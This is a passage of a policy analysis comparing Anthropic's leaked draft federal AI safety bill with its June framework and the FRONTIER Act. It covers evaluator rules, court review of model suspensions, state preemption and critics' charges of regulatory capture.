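Provos would rather put the enforceable rules on the physical steps between advice and harm, such as ordering synthetic DNA. He cites a trial in which 5.2% of novices with access to frontier models completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so the difference is about one person, and the models dated from mid-2025. It is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. DNA screening is still a good idea, and Anthropic recommends it too, but it would do nothing to stop a cyberattack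 or the theft of a model.

### The draft that Politico published

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
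| Evaluators | Government standards, and possibly licences | Register with the Commerce Department, no licence | Licensed for the largest developers |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | Imminent catastrophe |
| Who decides | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce, with court review afterwards |
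| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and no state power to suspend models over catastrophic risk | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in how quickly the government could act. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act without going to court first. It could suspend a model for up to 45 days, then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that order if it made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026),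 the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June a Commerce order took its two newest models off the market for 19 days, and under the FRONTIER Act no court could normally review the initial suspension before Commerce issued a final order. But a model that is helping someone make a virus can do irreversible harm before a court rules. The June framework had suggested a sensible compromise, in which an emergency order takes effect at once but expires unless a court upholds it.

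The rules on evaluators are harder to defend. In June, Anthropic itself had warned that companies might choose the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent this. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft also let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audits. The more important difference between the two is that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed.

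Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to describe how they secure "nonpublic" weights. The word "nonpublic" exempts published models, as SB 53 does. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights would still require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could discount information in that assessment if people can already find it elsewhere, much as under SB 1047, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

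### Too weak for safety advocates

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He defended requiring the government to go through a court but said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said it was probably time to revisit the definition of catastrophe, which came from California law. As of 20 October, these changes were still only planned.

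The advocates' complaint is nearly the opposite of Provos's, and the draft supports theirs better. Cheap, self-certified evaluators would save a challenger money too, so the evaluation rules are a poor way to raise rivals' costs. The rules would be very useful to a company that wanted light regulation for itself, especially since the draft would also override stricter state laws. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worried more that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

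Anthropic's public and private positions also differed, which bears on its motives. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that in June the company publicly urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. By the framework's own test, the draft was too weak to justify an override. Cimino's explanation is that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wants, and that some members of Congress will vote only for a bill that constrains regulation. That is plausible, but a company normally opens a negotiation by asking for more than it expects to get.

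The gap is evidence that Anthropic put its own freedom to operate ahead of some of its stated safety aims, but not that it planned to shut out smaller developers or open models. If Congress passed a weak law because of the draft, that would still be regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it. State laws may already show a mild form of this pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

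Anthropic probably has considerable influence on the federal outcome. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing it, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.
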